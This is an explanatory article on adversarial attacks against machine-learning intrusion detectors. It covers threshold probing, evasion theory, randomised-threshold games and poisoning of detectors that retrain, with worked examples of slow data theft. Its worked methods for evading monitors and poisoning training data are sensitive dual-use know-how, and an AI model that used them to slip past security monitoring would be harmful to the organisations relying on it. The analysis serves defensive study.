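# Attacks on machine-learning intrusion detection: probing thresholds, hiding in noise, exhausting computation and poisoning training data

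## How a learning intrusion detector decides, and what an attacker can reach

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a computer and raises an alert when activity looks malicious. Many compare activity with expert-written descriptions of known attacks. Others learn from data what normal or malicious activity looks like, so they can flag intrusions that no expert has described.

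A detector that learns gives an intruder more to attack. An intruder who understands how it learns can keep an attack just below the level that triggers an alert, bury the attack among other alerts, overload the detector with work, or corrupt the data it learns from. Security researchers have studied such attacks since at least the mid-2000s.

Researchers usually test a detector on a static dataset, a fixed recording of activity, and report how many of the recorded attacks it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Because recorded attacks cannot react, a high score does not show how the detector would fare against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response.

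### From traffic to alert

Network intrusion detection starts with capturing traffic. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical set-up, in which the router at the edge of an organisation's network forwards traffic to the detector. Older detectors read the contents of each packet. That can be accurate, but it takes a lot of computing power and fails when the sender encrypts the traffic, so many newer detectors read summaries such as flow records. A flow record describes a whole exchange between two machines in a few numbers, such as how long it lasted and how many bytes were sent. *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2021) assumes a common workflow in which one program saves the raw packets and another then converts them into flow records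 in a format called NetFlow.

The system computes features, the numbers that the model takes as input, from the packets or the flow records. Suppose a very simple detector monitors one office computer using a single feature, the megabytes the computer sends out each hour. During training, this feature has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of 10. The detector scores each new hour by how many standard deviations it is above the mean, so an hour with 125 megabytes scores 2.5 and an hour with 140 scores 4. It raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold of 3, which corresponds to 130 megabytes. Real detectors combine many features and have a more complicated boundary between normal and suspicious, but they also produce a score or a class and apply a rule for when to alert.

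The alert appears on a console. In a larger organisation, the console belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts. An analyst decides which alerts deserve a closer look and may then block a machine or write a new rule. Until then, an intruder on the office computer may have had no sign of the alert.

A detector also needs retraining when normal traffic changes. If the computer's owner starts a job that involves sending video, 150 megabytes an hour becomes ordinary, and a detector with the old mean would raise an alert every hour. Researchers call such changes concept drift. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) describes two remedies. A system can retrain whenever it detects drift, or it can retrain on recent data at regular intervals, which takes less computation.

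The recent data a detector learns from may include an intruder's traffic. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) listed among the problems of anomaly detection that an attacker could teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) extended the point to systems that learn continuously, arguing that because their decision rules change over time, an adversary has a chance to steer the change, and a gradual push may be hard to notice.

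Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) observes that an attacker with some control over either the training data or the future data can easily break this assumption, and it regards learning under those conditions as the central problem of the field. An ordinary test on a static dataset also assumes stationarity, because researchers train on one part of a recording and test on another.

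### Kinds of detector

Signature detection looks for patterns specified in advance. It raises few false alarms where the attacks are well defined, but it misses attacks it has no signature for. A more general signature covers more variants of an attack but, as Axelsson notes, also matches more innocent activity.

An anomaly detector, like the one in the example, learns normal activity and flags what departs from it. This lets it catch new kinds of attack. But unusual activity is often harmless, so the detector will also flag false alarms, such as the first large backup on a quiet computer.

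A supervised detector uses labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic to look for the rule that best separates them. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, an organisation can use its own regular traffic as the benign examples and either generate the malicious ones or take them from outside security feeds. The detector can recognise variants of attacks in its training data, but a new attack that resembles normal traffic more than it resembles those attacks is likely to get past.

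Systems also differ in what they watch. Scarfone and Mell, in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, distinguish network-based systems, wireless systems, network behaviour analysis (which looks for unusual patterns of traffic) and host-based systems, which run on a single computer. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products are host-based systems that watch for malicious behaviour and can block it. Blocking gives an attacker feedback that a silent alert does not, because the attacker can see that the program has suddenly stopped working.

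What an attacker can reach also depends on who trains the model. If an organisation trains its own detector, the training data and the model's settings are on its premises. If it buys one, the vendor holds both, and the organisation may know little more about the model than the intruder does.

### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

In the running example, an intruder who takes 20 megabytes in an average hour brings the total to 120 and raises no alert. The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Suppose an organisation runs the same detector on 1,000 such computers, for a total of 24,000 computer-hours a day, and normal hourly volumes follow a bell curve (real traffic does so only roughly, if at all). Simple arithmetic then gives the following.

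| Alert above | Normal hours over the threshold | False alerts a day | Chance of an alert if an intruder adds 20 MB to a random hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 MB | 15.9% | about 3,800 | 84% |
| 120 MB | 2.3% | about 550 | 50% |
| 130 MB | 0.13% | about 32 | 16% |
| 140 MB | 0.003% | about 1 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 130 to 120 roughly triples the chance of catching the theft and multiplies the false alerts by 17. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all possible thresholds. At one end the detector flags everything and at the other it flags nothing. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve, and improving the curve requires a better model or better features.

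The last column also depends on the size of the theft, which an adaptive attacker can choose. If the intruder added 50 megabytes to the hour, the detector with its threshold at 130 would catch it 98% of the time. The same detector would therefore score 98% on a dataset of thefts that large and 16% on a dataset of small ones.

False alarms weigh so heavily because intrusions are rare. Take a detector that examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. It catches 95% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which sounds very good. That makes 19 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The probability that a given alert is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

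P(intrusion | alert) = (0.00002 × 0.95) / (0.00002 × 0.95 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.019

Under 2% of the alerts are real. The base-rate fallacy is to judge the detector by its 95% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate while forgetting how few events were malicious to begin with. Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, hides the problem. This detector's accuracy is 99.9%, but a detector that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 99.998%.

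Axelsson made this argument using an imaginary installation with a few tens of workstations. It produced 1,000,000 audit records a day, with two intrusions that each touched ten records. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alerts would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion. At a false alarm rate of 0.001%, 66% would be correct, or 58% if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. The detection rate therefore matters much less than the false alarm rate. Axelsson also compared published results for several detectors, and some had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his target.

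Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, which he described as subjective. If intrusions touched ten times as many records, 200 in a million, about 16% of the alerts in the calculation above would be real, which is still discouraging for the person reading them. The number of alerts also depends on what the detector treats as one event. When he grouped ten records into one event, false alerts fell from 1,000 a day to 100, but the share of all alerts that were real stayed at 2%.

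The weaker part of Axelsson's argument is his expectation that an analyst who sees mostly false alarms will start ignoring all alarms. He found no experiments on intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships. Researchers have since measured real alert queues. Even without this claim about analysts, the calculation explains why defenders leave the threshold high enough for an intruder to stay below it.

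### What an attacker can know, observe and change

Barreno and colleagues used a network intrusion detector as their running example in 2006. They reserved "attack" for actions that target the learning system and used "intrusion" for those that target the computer it guards. Most later papers use "attack" for both. They sorted attacks on the learning system along three axes.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes the model already makes, without changing its training. The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets malicious activity classified as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless and an administrator may switch it off. The third axis, specificity, ranges from attackers who need one particular intrusion to succeed to those who would accept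 any. In the running example, keeping a theft under 130 megabytes an hour is an exploratory integrity attack, and slowly raising the computer's traffic so that the detector learns a mean of 150 is a causative integrity attack.

The 2010 version of the taxonomy keeps the axes but ties availability more closely to false positives, meaning normal activity that the detector blocks or flags. An attack that delays the detector's answers but leaves them correct does not fit easily into either version. The March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) covers that case by defining an availability attack as interference with timely and reliable access to a system. It includes energy-latency attacks, which an attacker can mount just by sending inputs to the model, and adds a third goal, privacy compromise, which covers extracting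 information about the training data or the model.

NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions instead of only classifying. It again arranges attacks by the type of learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

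The 2025 edition lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control over some of the training data, the labels on training examples, the model's parameters, the source code, or the data the model sees in use, and the ability to send queries and see the answers. Any intruder has some control over the data in use, because the detector examines the intruder's own traffic. Evasion, which means changing an attack so that a trained detector does not flag it, needs little else. Poisoning needs influence over the training data. A backdoor, a poisoning effect that makes the detector err only when a chosen pattern is present, usually needs control over the data in use as well, because the attacker has to plant the pattern in training and show it again later.

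Attackers also differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker does not, and grey-box attackers fall in between, for example by knowing the features but not the model's settings. A black-box attacker who can see how the detector responds can learn from the responses directly or use them to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the detector. The attacker can then develop an attack on the surrogate and hope it transfers to the detector.

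Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge and access a real intruder could have. Barreno and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, and they say they prefer to overestimate the opponent. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. That reasoning fits a model that a cloud company rents out, but it fits a network detector poorly because the detector's answers go to the defender's console and, as elShehaby and Matrawy object, outsiders cannot see them.

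In describing the obstacles to an attack, Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the intruder already controls at least one computer inside the network. Each test input is suspicious traffic that another defence may notice, so the intruder has to send few of them, slowly, over days or weeks. The intruder can get feedback in three situations: the detector automatically blocks what it flags, the intruder has got into the detector's logs or console, or the organisation uses a commercial product that the intruder can buy and experiment with elsewhere. Apruzzese and colleagues judge that the most realistic attacker can guess some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

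That ranking comes from reasoning about how organisations build and protect their networks, and one step seems weakly supported. The authors accept that an intruder's traffic might end up in the retraining data, but they call such an attack unfeasible unless the intruder can check that it did. If a detector like the one in the example retrains on every hour it records, the intruder has little to check, because any traffic they send enters the training set, at least until an analyst removes it.

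A real intruder also has to change the traffic itself and let the detector compute the numbers that the model sees. Those numbers are the feature space, and the packets, files or commands that the attacker controls are the problem space. Many published attacks alter the numbers directly, which in practice would require control of the detector's feature extraction. elShehaby and Matrawy give the example of a feature that records the longest packet in an exchange. To raise it, the attacker has to send a longer packet, and the change has to survive feature extraction and any rescaling before the model sees it. The altered traffic must also still do its job, and the resulting numbers must be possible. Apruzzese and colleagues mention that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes, a limit that an algorithm editing the numbers directly could easily violate. In the running example, an intruder with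 180 megabytes to steal can't just change that figure to 120 and has to spread the transfer over more hours.

The four attacks affect different parts of the pipeline. Probing targets the score and the threshold by sending test inputs to learn where the threshold lies. Hiding in noise targets the alert queue and the analyst, and can succeed even when the model has classified everything correctly. Exhausting computation targets capture, feature extraction and scoring. Poisoning targets the training data, and is easiest where the detector retrains on recent traffic.

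## Theory of evasion: what it costs to find and stay under a threshold

An intruder usually has a preferred attack that the detector would flag, and has to settle for a less convenient one that it would not. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this choice into an optimisation problem. Let x be the feature values of a possible substitute for the preferred attack, cost(x) what the substitution costs the intruder, score(x) the detector's score and T its threshold. In this notation, the intruder's problem is:

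minimise cost(x) subject to score(x) ≤ T

Lowd and Meek compute the cost of a substitute attack by multiplying the change in each feature by a weight for how much the intruder minds that change, then adding the results. They call the lowest cost of a substitute that evades the detector the minimal adversarial cost. A detector for which this cost is high hinders intruders even if it never catches one.

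The altered attack also has to work, and the intruder has to produce it as real traffic. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, build both requirements into the problem:

minimise score(features(t′)) + λ × distance(t′, t), where t′ is a version of t that still does its job

Here t is the original malicious traffic, t′ is the altered traffic, and λ is the weight the intruder gives to the effort of altering it. The intruder now minimises the score as well as the effort, which suits someone who does not know where the threshold is.

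In the running example, the detector has a mean of 100 megabytes an hour, a standard deviation of 10 and a threshold at 130. Suppose the intruder has 1,000 megabytes to steal and would like to send them all at once. To steal all of it without crossing the threshold, and with the least delay, the intruder spreads the transfer over as few hours as the threshold allows.

### Seven probes and a slow theft

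Assume for now that the intruder can bring the computer's hourly total to any chosen figure and can see whether each hour raises an alert. The intruder knows that the threshold lies between 100 and 228 megabytes, a range of 128. Using binary search, the intruder tries the middle of the range, discards the half that the result rules out, and repeats. The first two totals, 164 and 132, raise alerts. The next four, 116, 124, 128 and 130, do not, and the seventh, 131, does. After these seven probes, the intruder knows the threshold to within one megabyte.

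Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) show in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that narrowing a range G to a precision η takes log₂(G/η) probes, rounded up, and that no method can guarantee this precision with fewer. Doubling the range adds only one probe.

Three of the seven probes set off alerts, though, and any of them might get the intruder thrown out. A more careful intruder could start at 101 megabytes and go up by one megabyte each hour, which takes 31 probes but sets off only one alert. The formula counts probes but not alerts, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that many real attackers would need to stay covert.

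The threshold limits how fast an intruder who knows it can steal data, but it does not prevent the theft. Holding the total at 129 megabytes leaves room for 29 stolen megabytes in an average hour, so stealing 1,000 megabytes takes 35 hours. If the defender lowered the threshold to 120, the intruder would hold the total at 119 and need 53 hours. The theft would take 18 hours longer, but the defender would get 17 times as many false alerts.

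The intruder has to watch the computer's ordinary traffic and top it up to 129 megabytes near the end of each hour. Adding a fixed 29 megabytes every hour would push the total above 130 in 46% of hours, because the ordinary volume varies. Anyone who plotted the traffic would find 35 hours at exactly 129 megabytes odd, but this detector would not flag them because its only feature is hourly volume.

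A detector that remembers earlier hours restricts the intruder more. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, describe a standard method called the cumulative sum (CUSUM). After each hour k, the detector updates a running total:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k))

The quantity z has to be negative on average in normal traffic so that S keeps falling back to zero. In the running example, z could be the hour's score minus 1, with an alert when S exceeds 5. An intruder who holds the total at 129 then adds 1.9 to S every hour and sets off an alert in the third hour, after taking 87 megabytes. To avoid the alert, the intruder has to keep the average total at about 110, which stretches the theft to around 100 hours. A busy week at the office could also push S over 5, so slowing the intruder this way may create a new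 kind of false alarm.

### Probing a detector with many features

If a detector uses more than one feature, the intruder has to find out which features matter as well as where the boundary is. Lowd and Meek solved this for linear detectors, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold.

The attacker starts with one example that the detector flags and one that it does not, and changes the flagged example to match the other, one feature at a time, until the detector's answer flips. The last feature changed must carry some weight, and binary search on it finds a point very close to the boundary. From there, the attacker moves each of the other features in turn until the answer flips again, and the distance moved gives that feature's weight relative to the first feature's. The lowest-cost disguise then changes only the feature with the highest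 ratio of weight to cost.

Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get as close as the attacker likes to the minimal cost, using a number of probes that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the attacker can change the chosen feature as far as necessary, but real features have limits. An intruder who prefers to hide by contacting fewer servers, for example, can't contact fewer than zero and may have to change a second feature too.

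Features that can only be present or absent are harder to handle. Even determining whether one of them can affect the classifier's answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Lowd and Meek found an algorithm that never makes more than twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes count equally. They tested it on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because the attacker couldn't find a first feature that affected the answer. In the remaining runs, at least half of the disguises needed no more than 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% more.

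The median number of probes needed to find those disguises ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and the worst run took nearly 6.5 million. A spammer can send thousands of messages to a test account, but an intruder who gets one probe an hour would need more than a year to send 9,000. A detector that scores each connection separately would allow faster probing, but the intruder would still have to send thousands of suspicious connections. Lowd and Meek pointed out, however, that they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and that an attacker who knows the field could need far fewer probes.

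In a 2012 journal paper, Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to detectors with a convex region on one side of the boundary. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Many anomaly detectors have a convex normal region, such as a sphere around the average of the training data.

If the malicious region is convex, an attacker needs few probes to find a disguise whose cost is close to the minimum. With D features, the attacker picks a cost and tries 2D disguises, each of which moves one feature up or down as far as that cost allows. If the detector flags them all, convexity means it also flags every mixture of them, so no disguise at that cost works and the attacker tries a higher cost. If it misses one, the attacker has a working disguise and tries a lower cost. With 50 features, a minimal cost initially known to within a factor of 128 and a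 tolerance of 10%, this binary search takes at most 600 probes. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 50.

The attacker never has to map the whole boundary, which for convex regions in general would take exponentially many probes. But the result is sensitive to how the intruder counts cost. If cost is straight-line distance in feature space instead of a sum of separate changes, Nelson and colleagues proved that every method needs at least this many probes in the worst case, where ε is the tolerance:

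((1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1))^((D−2)/2)

For 50 features and a tolerance of 10%, that is more than a billion billion. If the intruder accepts up to twice the minimum, it is only about 1,000. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from trying to get very close to the minimum.

Anomaly detectors with a convex normal region call for a different algorithm, based on random walks inside that region. The number of probes grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. For 50 features, that is about 300 million probes before any constant factors, which is far too many for a real network, although complexity theory counts the algorithm as efficient. An intruder who only needs a disguise that evades the detector can instead use binary search along the straight line from the preferred attack to any known normal example. This finds a point just inside the normal region in a handful of probes, however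 many features there are. That point may be far from the preferred attack, though, and the intruder may not be able to turn it into working traffic.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, dropped the restrictions on shape. They proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of model from examples, an attacker who observes enough of the finished model's outputs can efficiently learn to copy it. The attacker treats the outputs as labels and runs the same kind of learning algorithm. The guarantee covers average accuracy over the inputs that the attacker observes. An intruder needs the copy to be right near the boundary, where ordinary traffic is scarce, so a copy with a very low error rate could still misclassify the intruder's attack.

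All of these results assume that the attacker sees the detector's answers, but intruders often get none and so cannot begin these searches. The query bounds also assume a fixed detector, known features, and an attacker who can submit any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues note that answers may be noisy or only partly visible, and that a query has to be a real object, such as an email, that produces the desired feature values. They left open whether their searches would work against a detector that keeps learning during the probing.

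### Evasion without answers

An intruder who knows what normal traffic looks like can sometimes estimate a detector's threshold without querying the detector. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) assume the intruder knows the detector's features and algorithm and has captured some normal packets. The intruder builds their own copy of the normal profile and estimates the threshold from the false-alarm rate that the defender probably accepts.

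This works well in the running example. An intruder on the computer can measure the mean of 100 megabytes and the standard deviation of 10. Assuming a bell curve and a defender who tolerates one false alert in 1,000 hours, the intruder would estimate the threshold at 131, one megabyte from the true value. That estimate might be badly wrong, so a cautious intruder could assume the defender tolerates one false alert in 100 hours, hold the total at 123 and finish in 44 hours. Seven answered probes would have shortened the theft by nine hours but raised three alerts. Hiding the answers therefore gains the defender very little when there is only one feature, though an intruder facing many features has to know the profile much better.

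Even an intruder with a perfect copy of the profile may struggle to compute a version of the attack that fits it. The detectors that Fogla and Lee studied read packet contents and learn which bytes, or short sequences of bytes, are common. The intruder re-encodes the attack so that its bytes look ordinary, but must include the decoding key, which has to look ordinary too. Each choice in the key affects every place where the same byte occurs, so a choice that makes one part of the packet look more ordinary can make another part look less so.

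Fogla and Lee represented the detector as a finite-state automaton, a set of states and permitted steps between them that accepts some byte strings and rejects the rest. They proved that finding a disguise, meaning a key whose output the automaton accepts, is NP-complete. Their proof converts any instance of 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of three-part logical conditions can all be true at once, into a disguise problem. A method that quickly found a disguise in every case would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

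NP-completeness gives the defender little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and an intruder only has to solve one case well enough to get under the threshold. Fogla and Lee expressed the problem as an integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers existed. Against a detector that modelled the frequency of single bytes, the solver took 6.5 seconds on average on a 2 GHz laptop processor and came within 0.2% of the best possible disguise. For a detector that modelled pairs of bytes, they used hill climbing, which starts with a random key and keeps making the change that helps most. Running 25,000 steps took ten minutes on average with their simpler encoding, though the search sometimes got stuck on a mediocre key.

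The single-byte test is weaker evidence against the hardness result than it looks, because the single-byte model may never have been a hard case. It has only one state, whereas the proof builds automata with a separate section for every condition in the puzzle. There is also no key for a solver to find if the parts of the attack that allow little variation, such as the bytes that exploit the flaw, already differ too much from the profile.

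Han and colleagues also assume an intruder who cannot see the detector's outputs. The intruder trains a surrogate model and, in the harder version of the problem, has to guess which features the detector uses as well. Theory does not guarantee that traffic which evades the surrogate will evade the real detector, so researchers have to test this experimentally.

### Setting the threshold as a game

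The best threshold and the intruder's best attack depend on each other. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) therefore recommends game theory for designing anomaly detectors. A common choice is a Stackelberg game, which models an adaptive attacker who observes the policy the defender has committed to and then picks the best response.

Ghafouri and colleagues used such a game for a detector that protects the sensors of a water network. Raising its threshold lengthens the delay before it notices an attack. Over a day of 24 hours, the defender's loss is:

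loss = 24 × (cost of a false alarm) × (false alarm rate) + (damage done before detection)

Damage depends on water demand, so the attacker chooses the hour at which an undetected attack would do the most damage. When each false alarm counted as a loss of 8, the best fixed threshold allowed a detection delay of six hours. The attacker's best response did 99 units of damage, and the total loss was about 182.

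The defender did better by changing the threshold during the day, even at a cost of 10 per change. The best schedule was lax in the morning and strict from midday, when demand was high. Damage fell to 39 and the total loss to about 139, although the combined cost of false alarms and threshold changes rose from 83 to 100. Once a change cost 45 or more, a fixed threshold was just as good. The model assumes that the attacker can work out the schedule.

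This game assumes that the detector notices every attack after some delay, so it leaves out slow attackers who are never detected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) points out this assumption and instead uses changing thresholds to limit the damage from attacks that stay hidden. Its defender does not know the attacker's aim and assigns probabilities to several possible ones.

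With a schedule, the attacker still knows the threshold at every hour. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný observe in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that a rational attacker can stay just below any fixed threshold, so in their game the defender draws the threshold at random. The game is not zero-sum, because a false alarm harms the defender without benefiting the attacker. According to *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018), analysis of such games shows that random thresholds may force a strategic attacker to use less efficient attacks.

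In the running example, suppose the defender draws a new threshold every hour, 120 with a probability of 5.8% and 140 otherwise. These odds produce the same number of false alerts as a fixed threshold of 130. The intruder knows the odds but not which threshold was drawn.

| | Fixed at 130 | Random: 120 or 140 |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day on 1,000 computers | about 32 | about 32 |
| Fastest theft of 1,000 MB that cannot set off an alert | 35 hours | 53 hours |
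| Theft of 1,000 MB at 39 MB an hour | alert in the first hour | done in 26 hours, 79% chance of an alert |
| Single theft of 39 MB in one hour | certain alert | 5.8% chance of an alert |

The random threshold makes the large theft either 18 hours slower or very risky, without adding any false alarms. But as the last row shows, a small, quick theft that the fixed threshold would have caught now usually succeeds, so the random threshold is better only if the defender worries more about large thefts than small ones.

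Random thresholds also make binary search unreliable, because it depends on the same probe getting the same answer every time. An hour at 125 megabytes would usually trigger no alert, but occasionally it would. To be 95% sure that a level is safe, the intruder would need about 50 hours at that level without an alert, which is longer than the whole theft takes against the fixed threshold.

A defender can randomise the model instead of the threshold. Vorobeychik and Li analysed a defender who picks one of two models at random for each input. If the models disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability p, an attacker who copies the system as well as possible still errs on Δ × min(p, 1−p) of inputs. For example, if the models have error rates of 4% and 2% and disagree on 5% of inputs, an even mix leaves the attacker with an error rate of 2.5% and raises the defender's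 from the better model's 2% to 3%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the defender values confusing the attacker. Both errors change linearly as p goes from 0 to one half, so the best choice is almost always either to mix the models evenly or to use only the better one. When Vorobeychik and Li modelled the attacks explicitly, they found that mixing evenly was best against highly targeted attacks, while using only the better model was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

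The benefit of switching between models at random also shrinks as the models improve, because two models with error rates of 4% and 2% can disagree on at most 6% of inputs. Vorobeychik and Li saw this with two spam filters trained on separate sets of features from Enron emails. Random switching made the filters much harder to copy when the filters had little training data, but the advantage faded as more data made them more alike.

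## Theory of poisoning: how far corrupted data can move a detector that keeps learning

The evasion results assume a detector that stays fixed while an intruder works around it. If the detector retrains on recent traffic, the intruder can also send it carefully chosen traffic until it accepts the intended attack. The theory of poisoning covers how much traffic this takes and when no amount is enough.

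Nelson and Joseph published the first analysis of this kind for an anomaly detector in a 2006 workshop paper. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) recount in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* that the problem came up during the design of virus and intrusion detectors. The detector in the analysis uses the mean of its training data as a centre and flags any point more than a fixed radius r away. It learns only from points it has accepted as normal, so an attacker can't shift the mean with extreme values.

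In the running example, r is 30 megabytes and the mean of 100 is calculated from 1,000 accepted hours. The theory requires two changes to the example: the detector also flags hours below 70, and r stays at 30 even if the spread of the data changes. The intruder wants to send 190 megabytes in one hour without an alert, so the mean has to rise by 60, to 160.

### Dragging the mean

The best point to send lies exactly on the edge, which at first is 130. Anything higher sets off an alert and never enters the training data, and anything lower pulls less. If the detector keeps all its data, the first such hour raises the mean by 30/1,001, or about 0.03 megabytes. The edge rises by the same amount, so the intruder can send slightly more in the next hour. But each point also adds to the mass of data that later points have to move, so the steps get smaller. With n honest points at the start, the shift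 after m attack points is:

shift = r × (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+m)) ≤ r × ln(1 + m/n)

Kloft and Laskov (2010) give this proof of Nelson and Joseph's result in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. If D is the desired shift measured in radii, the bound gives the attacker's minimum effort:

m ≥ n(e^D − 1)

For D = 2, the intruder needs about 6,400 hours, or nearly nine months. A shift of three radii would take about 19,000 hours. This assumes that all the new points come from the intruder, which is realistic here because the intruder can top up this computer's traffic every hour.

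It also assumes that the detector updates after every point. Barreno and colleagues, who state the same bound, consider a detector that retrains in rounds. One round cannot move the mean by more than r, however much data the attacker sends, because every point must fit inside the old edge. The attacker therefore does best to spread the points over many rounds. Extending their calculation to include the 1,000 honest hours gives about 26,000 attack points if the detector retrains three times during the attack, and about 8,300 if it retrains ten times.

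### What forgetting costs

A detector that never discards anything becomes harder to poison as it ages, but it also becomes slower to follow honest changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed detectors with a limited memory of n points. In the simplest version, each new point x replaces a point's worth of average old data:

new mean = old mean + (x − old mean)/n

Every point on the edge now moves the mean by r/n, no matter how many came before, so D = m/n. The intruder needs 2,000 hours, or 83 days. The effort grows in proportion to the shift, rather than exponentially as before.

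Discarding a random old point has the same effect on average. Kloft and Laskov group discarding the oldest point with these rules, but in the running example it is worse for the defender. At first, each attack point replaces an hour of normal traffic of around 100 megabytes, which is further from the new point than the raised mean is, so the mean moves more. By their update formula, the intruder needs only about 1,160 hours.

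The table compares the effort of poisoning with the time the detector takes to adapt to a legitimate change. The third column assumes a lasting change small enough for the detector to accept the new hours.

| What the detector keeps | Points stored at the start | Honest points to absorb half of a lasting change | Attack points to make 190 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
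| Everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 64,000 |
| Fixed amount, replacing average data | 1,000 | about 690 | 2,000 |
| Fixed amount, replacing average data | 10,000 | about 6,900 | 20,000 |
| Fixed amount, discarding the oldest | 1,000 | 500 | about 1,160 |

With any of these rules, making the memory ten times as long slows both the attack and the detector's adaptation by a factor of ten. If the owner's new job suddenly raises the volume to 150 megabytes an hour, however, the detector learns from none of the new hours and does not adapt until someone resets it.

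The choice of rule matters much less for an attack that lies just outside the edge. To raise the mean by 3 megabytes, the intruder needs 105 hours if the detector keeps everything, 100 if it replaces average data and 95 if it discards the oldest. The exponential bound protects only against attacks that are far from normal.

Another rule discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which preserves the variety of the data. Kloft and Laskov had no formula for this case, so they simulated it with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 features. The mean still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and it moved faster with more features. With many features, this rule did worse than replacing average data.

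Poisoning is a poor way to steal data in bulk. During the 2,000 hours spent raising the threshold, the intruder could send out about 120 gigabytes of stolen data as filler, but half of that would have fitted under the original threshold. Poisoning makes sense only for an attack that the intruder cannot split up, such as a burst that must happen within one hour or an exploit that must fit in one request.

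### Why the attacker's share matters more than patience

Now suppose that the attacker supplies only a share v of the accepted data and that the rest is honest traffic with an average of 100. Each attack point pushes the mean up by r/n. If the mean has already risen by s, each honest point pulls it back by s/n on average. The mean stops rising when the two balance:

v × r = (1 − v) × s, so s = vr/(1 − v)

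With a share of 10%, the shift settles at about 3.3 megabytes. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove the full course of the expected shift after i points for a detector that replaces average data:

expected shift = r × v/(1 − v) × (1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i)

The last factor rises towards 1. If the attacker controls 10% of the data, the mean has covered 95% of the distance to its limit after about 3,300 points, and continuing for another ten years gains the attacker less than 0.2 megabytes. To get 190 megabytes accepted, the attacker would need to control two thirds of the data.

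The memory length n affects how quickly the mean reaches its limit, but not the limit itself. The same balance applies whether the detector keeps every point or discards the oldest, so once enough honest traffic keeps arriving, a short memory no longer raises the limit on how far the attacker can move the mean, though it does make the mean fluctuate more. This weakens the trade-off between adapting and resisting poisoning, as long as the attacker's share of the traffic stays small.

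The attacker's share of the data depends on how the defender pools it. An intruder who adds to one computer's traffic every hour supplies all the data for a detector that learns from that computer alone, so there is no limit on how far the intruder can move the detector. If one detector learns a common mean from 1,000 such computers, the same intruder supplies 0.1% of the data and can shift the mean by 0.03 megabytes. Shifting it by 3.3 megabytes would take 100 compromised computers. However, a common mean describes each computer less well than a mean learned from that computer alone.

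The proof also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even after the mean has moved. But a raised mean puts quiet hours below the lower edge, so the detector rejects the points that would pull the mean back down. If honest volumes follow the bell curve from the running example, the mean never settles once the attacker sends about a third of the traffic, whereas the formula predicts a shift of 15 megabytes for that share.

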